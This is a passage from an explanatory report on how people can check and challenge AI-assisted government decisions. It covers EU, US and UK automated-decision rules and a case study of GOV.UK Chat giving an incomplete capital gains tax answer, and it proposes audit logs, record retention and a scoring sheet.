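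It is also uncertain whether *SCHUFA* covers summaries. A credit score points towards granting or refusing a loan, while a neutral summary of medical reports doesn't favour either outcome. But if the caseworker reads nothing else, the woman could argue that the model effectively determined the outcome by selecting which facts the caseworker saw. Her argument would be much stronger if the model had also commented on the mobility criterion.

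The Court strengthened the right to information in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed.

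### American and British rules

In the United States, the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats a federal agency's use of AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to important government services. As in the EU, having a person involved doesn't by itself stop a use from counting as high-impact.

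For high-impact uses, agencies have to test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They should also offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum and dropped its requirement that agencies notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. Without a notice, someone may not know there is an AI output to challenge. M-25-21 is an instruction to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover benefits that states run under their own rules, and a claimant can't rely on it as she could on a statute. A later memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires the language models agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically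 neutral, but leaves the safeguards for high-impact uses in place.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. If a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must give people information about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

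The Act also made it easier to use automated decisions. The old law banned significant automated decisions with a few exceptions, but the new one generally allows them with these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow or widen the protection without a new Act. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU's legal system.

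### What the claimant can demand

Which of these protections the woman gets depends on where she lives and how the caseworker uses the summary.

| Rules | When they protect her | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once the postponed rules apply | The summary tool is high-risk | Notice that the agency uses it, and an explanation of its role |
| EU data protection law | The decision counts as automated, possibly because the caseworker relies strongly on the output | An account of how the system used her data, and the safeguards in EU or national law |
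| US memorandum M-25-21 | The summary is a principal basis for a federal agency's decision | A timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| UK data protection law | The decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |

If the tool only summarises and the caseworker reads the reports, the claimant probably gets none of these special protections, which is reasonable because a person has considered her evidence. If the caseworker reads only the summary, the British test should protect her, since someone who never sees the evidence can hardly be meaningfully involved in weighing it. The American test might also protect her if the summary was a principal basis for the decision, and EU data protection law might if courts extend *SCHUFA* to summaries. The EU AI Act could still exempt the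 tool. To use any of these protections, she would first have to find out that the caseworker hadn't read the reports.

Two ordinary rights may help her more, because neither requires her to prove how much the caseworker relied on the model. In the EU and the UK, she can ask for a copy of the personal data the agency holds about her, which should include the summary if the agency kept it. She could then compare it with her medical reports and notice that the physiotherapist's remark is missing. She can also usually appeal against a refusal of benefits, whether or not the agency used AI, and the person hearing the appeal can change the outcome.

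### Who answers for an error nobody could catch?

Critics say oversight duties can make officials answerable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an official can likewise take the blame for a system's failure, protecting the organisations that built and bought it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can also make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, even though people often fail to correct its mistakes.

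Officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said that public agency staff outside digital teams often had limited digital skills and very heavy workloads, so they saw supervising imperfect tools as another burden. Concerns about duties falling on the wrong people also arise in arbitration. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen institutions warned the European Commission that its draft guidelines could impose obligations on the wrong parties and obscure who is accountable for AI-assisted decisions.

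Defenders of human oversight can reply that the EU AI Act puts its oversight duties on organisations. The provider has to build a system that people can supervise, and the agency has to give its reviewers training, authority and support. If a caseworker has 21 minutes for a file that takes 25 minutes just to read, the agency hasn't made real oversight possible. Removing the caseworker would let the errors they do catch reach claimants too.

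This reply works for high-risk systems but not for exempt ones. The summary tool is exempt partly because the caseworker must review the reports. But once it is exempt, the provider no longer has to design it for oversight, and the agency has no duty under Article 26 to train or support the caseworker, who is still responsible for the decision.

The European Commission could reduce this problem before it adopts the final guidelines by allowing the exemption for summaries only if the provider has tested them for serious omissions and each statement links to the page it came from. Agencies could also be required to show, using their own workload figures, that staff have time to read the reports. If the model still omitted something that a caseworker couldn't reasonably have noticed, the agency should correct the decision and pay what it owes, without first having to establish that the caseworker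 was at fault.

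## Testing one answer: can it be checked and challenged?

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. LITRG reports that the chatbot answered no. That answer came from an official app and is wrong for many of the people who might ask, so it is a good case for testing whether an answer can be checked and challenged.

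Capital gains tax is a tax on the profit from disposing of something that has gone up in value. British tax law generally treats someone who gives away a house as having sold it at its market value on the day of the gift. People naturally assume that a gift produces no profit, since no money changes hands. Suppose a woman bought a house for £150,000, has always let it to tenants, and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. Her gain is £100,000, and at the higher rate of 24% she would owe roughly £23,000.

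If she had lived there throughout, she would probably owe nothing, because relief for a main home would cover the gain. In *Gift of house to my sister*, Weller starts from the rule that the gift is a disposal at market value, even though he expects no tax for the reader, who had lived alone for 20 years in a house worth £75,000. So the chatbot's "no" is right for some givers, but only because of a relief it should have mentioned.

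### Checking the claim against its source

To check an answer, a reader first splits it into claims. This answer contains one explicit claim, that the gift triggers no tax. That would be true for everyone who asks only if gifts to a sister were exempt or relief always covered the gain, and neither is the case.

The reader then looks for the passage behind the claim. GOV.UK Chat lists the pages it used under each answer, but LITRG didn't publish the links it received. The likely source is the page on gifts in the official guide *Capital Gains Tax*. It explains in some detail that people don't usually pay the tax on gifts to a spouse, a civil partner or a charity, but only one line covers gifts to a sister: "The normal rules apply for gifts to others."

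The page doesn't set out the normal rules. A table on a separate page of *Capital Gains Tax*, about market value, shows that the giver should value a gift at the date it was given. To find the mistake, a reader has to open both pages and realise that the tax can apply even though nobody paid for the gift.

The gifts page doesn't support the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't plainly contradict it either. Someone who followed a link to it would find several kinds of tax-free gift and could easily be reassured. The guidance can be confusing. Meins (2024) wrote on a public forum run by HMRC, the tax authority, that he wanted to give his brother a house he hadn't lived in for years, but couldn't work out from GOV.UK whether he would owe tax, since he had made no "gain".

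HMRC has stated the rule clearly elsewhere. In its staff manual, it explains in one sentence that someone who gives away an asset counts as disposing of it at market value, but GOV.UK Chat doesn't use the manuals. An HMRC helpsheet gives the example of someone who sells a shop worth £100,000 to a brother for £40,000. Without relief, the seller's tax is based on the full £100,000.

The next check is whether the source is current, which a reader often can't tell from the page. According to Tax Adviser's *HMRC's Guidance Strategy Forum*, GOV.UK's mainstream pages don't display their updates. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* warns of "silent" changes and suggests looking for older versions in the government's web archive. But the market value rule is decades old, so an outdated page is unlikely to explain this error.

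The source also has to come from a body entitled to state the rule. According to Parallel Parliament's *Taxation*, HMRC is responsible for the accuracy of all its guidance, although the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK Chat, administers some of the most-used pages. The gifts page passes this check, though LITRG cautions that even official guidance isn't necessarily a definitive statement of the law.

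The answer fails to cover this person's facts. LITRG's question, as reported, didn't include what the giver had paid for the house or whether they had lived in it. HMRC's *BIM00520*, a page of guidance for staff, warns that people making simple enquiries may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. It tells staff to find out as much as possible before advising. The chatbot could have asked about the price and whether the giver had lived there, or explained that the answer depends on these details.

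Finally, the reader has to look for what the answer leaves out, which checking its links won't reveal. One way is to ask the chatbot when the opposite answer would be true, for example when someone would have to pay tax on a house they gave to a relative. This may bring out omitted details, as happened when Which? asked about Making Tax Digital by name. The second answer may also be wrong, so it is only a reason to check further.

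### Finding someone who can correct it

Suppose the woman with the let house believes the answer and transfers it. To challenge the answer later, she needs to show what the chatbot told her and which pages it used. Which? reports that her conversation history lasts 90 days and that the government keeps logs for 12 months. She can ask the Government Digital Service (GDS) for a copy of her personal data under its privacy notice. GDS wrote that notice for a test version, but Freelance Informer quoted similar wording after the launch. She should get the question and answer, but she may not get the passages the model received or the instructions it followed.

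She must then find the right organisation. GDS runs the chatbot and can correct it, but it can't decide her tax bill. That is up to HMRC, which can also correct its own guidance. HMRC has closed the forums where Meins asked his question, and LITRG found a 27-minute queue for HMRC's income tax webchat.

HMRC also has a clearance service for people who need further advice. They must first read the relevant guidance or contact a helpline, and meet other conditions. govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to official pages, records that HMRC updated the service's guidance in August to explain when people can rely on a clearance. The service is much more useful before the transfer, because if the sister returned the house, that would be a second gift and wouldn't normally cancel the tax on the first.

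### When HMRC must honour wrong advice

HMRC generally has to collect the tax the law requires, even if it gave someone the wrong advice. The main exception is a legitimate expectation, which arises when a public body has led someone to expect certain treatment and going back on it would be seriously unfair. HMRC's *ADML1300*, a page of its staff manual, sets six tests, all of which a taxpayer must meet. The right-hand column applies them to the woman with the let house.

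| HMRC is bound only if... | The gift to the sister |
|---|---|
| she made clear that she wanted fully considered advice and how she would use it | Unlikely from a one-line question |
| she gave all the relevant information | No, because she didn't mention the tenants or the purchase price |
| the advice was clear, unambiguous and unqualified | The "no" was clear, but the app warned her to check it |
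| she acted because of the advice | Possible, if she can prove it |
| she would be worse off than if the advice had been correct | Yes, if she would otherwise have kept the house |
| applying the law would be so unfair that it abused HMRC's power | Very hard to show |

It isn't clear that these tests apply. HMRC's *ADML1100* limits them to advice HMRC gives about a particular person's affairs, such as a letter or a phone call, and refers cases about misleading published guidance to other teams. An answer from another department's chatbot is neither HMRC advice nor HMRC's published guidance. Under *ADML2200*, staff are to ask a policy team about any other way HMRC may have misled someone, so the woman can't easily predict how HMRC would treat her case.

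Taxpayers sometimes succeed in holding HMRC to its guidance. In *Vacation Rentals*, the Upper Tribunal held that a company could expect HMRC to apply its published guidance on card handling services (Tax Adviser's *Critical importance*). But in a case brought by a company called Aozora, the judge found no evidence that it had relied on HMRC's manual. The tax lawyer Catherine Robbins told International Adviser that taxpayers have to prove their reliance "probably years after the event". Sarah Ling of the law firm Macfarlanes advises taxpayers to document their reliance on clear guidance. Aozora brought its case by judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Such a case could easily cost more than £23,000.

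### How warnings weaken a claim

GOV.UK Chat's terms make users responsible for checking its answers, and each answer comes with a reminder to check. In the terms for the *GOV.UK app*, which contains the chatbot, the Government Digital Service adds that it doesn't publish advice there and, with some exceptions, isn't liable for losses. These warnings make it harder for users to argue that an answer was given without qualification or that relying on it was reasonable. Which? concludes that users are unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming the chatbot.

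In *Samarkand*, a case about HMRC's manuals, the passages the taxpayer relied on contained many warnings about tax avoidance, which helped the tribunal conclude that HMRC wasn't bound, according to the magazine Taxation. Those warnings concerned the kind of arrangement in dispute. GOV.UK Chat, however, attaches the same general warning to right and wrong answers alike, so the warning doesn't help users spot which answers need more checking.

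A warning to check the links is also less convincing when the linked page doesn't reveal the mistake. If the woman opened the gifts page and still believed the answer, she did what GDS asked. That probably wouldn't cancel the tax, but it should help her argue against a penalty, since HMRC considers whether taxpayers took reasonable steps to check their returns (Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*). LITRG recommends keeping screenshots of the chatbot's answers and dated copies of the guidance. A copy of the gifts page would show what she found when she checked.

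The government's messages about trust also conflict. *Spotting bad tax advice online*, a page from a government campaign, warns people about tax answers from AI chats and tells them to check GOV.UK for guidance they can trust. But GOV.UK Chat is itself an AI chat in the official GOV.UK app, so a user might reasonably think it was the place to check other chatbots' answers.

Even when HMRC isn't bound by wrong advice, it can pay redress. HMRC's complaints guidance, *CRG3200*, treats misleading advice as a mistake in most cases, including in published guidance. In one example, HMRC wrongly told someone that a pension contribution qualified for tax relief. It later made up the lost interest and paid the person's professional fees. The woman might likewise recover an adviser's fee but still owe the £23,000. To recover the fee, she would first have to persuade HMRC that an answer from GDS's chatbot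 was HMRC's mistake.

According to the same guidance, some complaints fail because neither side can prove what was said. A complete record of a chatbot's answer would provide that proof, which is often impossible to get for an unrecorded phone call.

### What the log should contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which model was running, which instructions it had and who approved them. That information is often scattered across software records and emails. The paper proposes recording technical changes and human decisions together, in chronological order, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

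The log has to identify both the model and the prompt, meaning the deployer's written instructions to the model. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) tested one model with fixed settings on 50 street-planning dilemmas. The model chose a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt from a single author, and in about half with prompts from a shared collection. The pilot was small and doesn't establish how much prompts affect tax answers, but it shows why recording the model's name alone isn't enough.

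The sample log below is for the sister question. The model is the one named in the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Answer number and time | 4417, 12 May 2026, 10:42 |
| Question | Do I pay capital gains tax if I give my house to my sister? |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4, version of 14 May 2025 |
| Prompt | Version 41, approved by the service manager on 28 April 2026 |
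| Passages retrieved | Gifts page, version of 6 April 2026; the market value page was not retrieved |
| Answer shown | No capital gains tax arises; one link, to the gifts page |
| Checks run | Personal data, passed; advice, passed; support from passages, passed in error; missing conditions, no check |
| Report received | 20 May: a tax charity reports that the market value rule is missing |
| Decision | 21 May: an HMRC specialist confirms the error and GDS names someone to correct it |
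| Correction | 27 May: HMRC adds the rule to the gifts page; GDS updates the search index, retests the question and adds it to the regular tests |
| People told | 27 May: GDS places a notice in the chat history of users who asked about gifts to relatives |

In this example, the search didn't find the market value page, so GDS should also improve the search. If the model had received both pages and ignored one, GDS would need to change the prompt or the model instead. Rewriting the source page helps in both cases, and also helps people who never use the chatbot. Rees reports that HMRC has already told staff to make new content "LLM ready", meaning easy for language models to use.

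According to its transparency record, GDS stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses. The record doesn't mention storing the versions of the prompt and each page, and GDS may struggle to reproduce an old answer without them.

Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to reveal tampering. In their design, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the hashes no longer match. Reports and corrections therefore go in as new entries linked to the original answer. A hash can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, and Ojewale and colleagues stress that a sequence of events doesn't by itself establish what caused the harm.

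Publishing all of this could expose private information or help people attack the system. Mushkani suggests making the history of a prompt public while limiting access to its text. In an individual dispute, GDS could give the user the whole entry, removing the prompt text if necessary, and let an independent reviewer see anything that was removed.

### Records that disappear before the dispute

Twelve months of logs is twice the six-month minimum that EU law will set for high-risk systems, but it is short for a tax dispute. Suppose the woman gets her answer on 12 May 2026 and transfers the house on 12 June.

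| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 August 2026 | Her 90-day chat history ends |
| 11 August 2026 | Her 60-day deadline to report the gift and pay the tax passes |
| 12 May 2027 | The 12-month log ends |
| 31 January 2028 | Her online tax return for 2026–27 is due |
| 31 January 2029 | Her usual deadline to amend that return passes |
| 5 April 2031 | HMRC's ordinary four-year limit for assessing the tax ends |

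GDS would delete the log more than eight months before the woman's return was due. HMRC usually allows people to amend a return for 12 months after the filing date, and in some cases it can assess unpaid tax long after four years. If HMRC questioned the gift in 2029, she could prove what the chatbot had told her only if she had saved a copy, which she would have had little reason to do if she believed that no tax was due.

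Keeping every conversation until 2031 would solve this problem but greatly reduce people's privacy. People may type in their salary, health problems or immigration history, and GDS groups each person's conversations using a code linked to their sign-in. The chatbot's filter for personal data won't catch most of these details. Most conversations will never lead to a dispute, and a larger store of them would do more damage if someone broke into it.

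GDS could instead offer a "save this answer" button that gives the user a dated file containing the question, answer, links and version numbers. GDS would keep only a hash of the file, and could delete the conversation after 12 months as it does now. In a dispute, the user would produce the file and GDS would check that its hash matched. GDS could also keep old prompts and page versions for longer, since they needn't contain anything about users. The button wouldn't help people who never pressed it, so the app should suggest saving answers about tax, benefits and legal deadlines.

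### A scoring sheet

A better answer to LITRG's question might read:

"You may have to pay capital gains tax if the house is worth more than you paid for it. The law treats the gift as a sale at market value on the day you give it, even if your sister pays nothing. If the house has been your only or main home for the whole time you have owned it, relief usually means there is no tax to pay. Has it been? If not, or if you aren't sure, it's worth checking with HMRC or a tax adviser before you transfer it."

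It would link to the pages on market value and main home relief, with the date of each version. The sheet scores both answers, with 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. The scores for the original assume that it linked to the gifts page.

| Question | Original | Corrected | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifiable** | | | |
| Does the cited source exist? | 2 | 2 | Both link to real pages |
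| Does it support the claim? | 0 | 2 | The gifts page doesn't exempt a sister |
| Can the reader tell whether it is current? | 1 | 2 | Only the corrected answer gives version dates |
| Does it come from a body entitled to state the rule? | 2 | 2 | HMRC is responsible for the guidance |
| Does the answer fit this person's facts? | 0 | 1 | The corrected answer asks about the main home, but not the price paid |
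| Does it include the conditions that could change it? | 0 | 2 | The original omits market value and main home relief |
| **Contestable** | | | |
| Can the person see what the answer relied on? | 1 | 2 | The original links to a page that may change without notice |
| Can the person obtain the record? | 1 | 1 | GDS deletes it after 12 months |
| Can the person reach someone able to correct it? | 1 | 1 | There are ways to report errors, but GDS and HMRC each control only part of the remedy |
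| Can the person get a remedy in time? | 0 | 1 | The corrected answer sends them for advice before the transfer |

Individual zeros matter more than the total score. The original answer scores 5 out of 12 for verifiability, with full marks for citing a real page from the right authority, yet following it could cost someone £23,000. A reader who finds a zero in the first group should check elsewhere before acting on the answer. If the zero is in the second group, the reader should get confirmation before doing anything hard to reverse.

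Rewriting the answer adds six points for verifiability but only two for contestability. To raise contestability further, GDS would have to let users keep a lasting record, and GDS and HMRC would have to agree which of them must respond when the chatbot gets someone's tax wrong.
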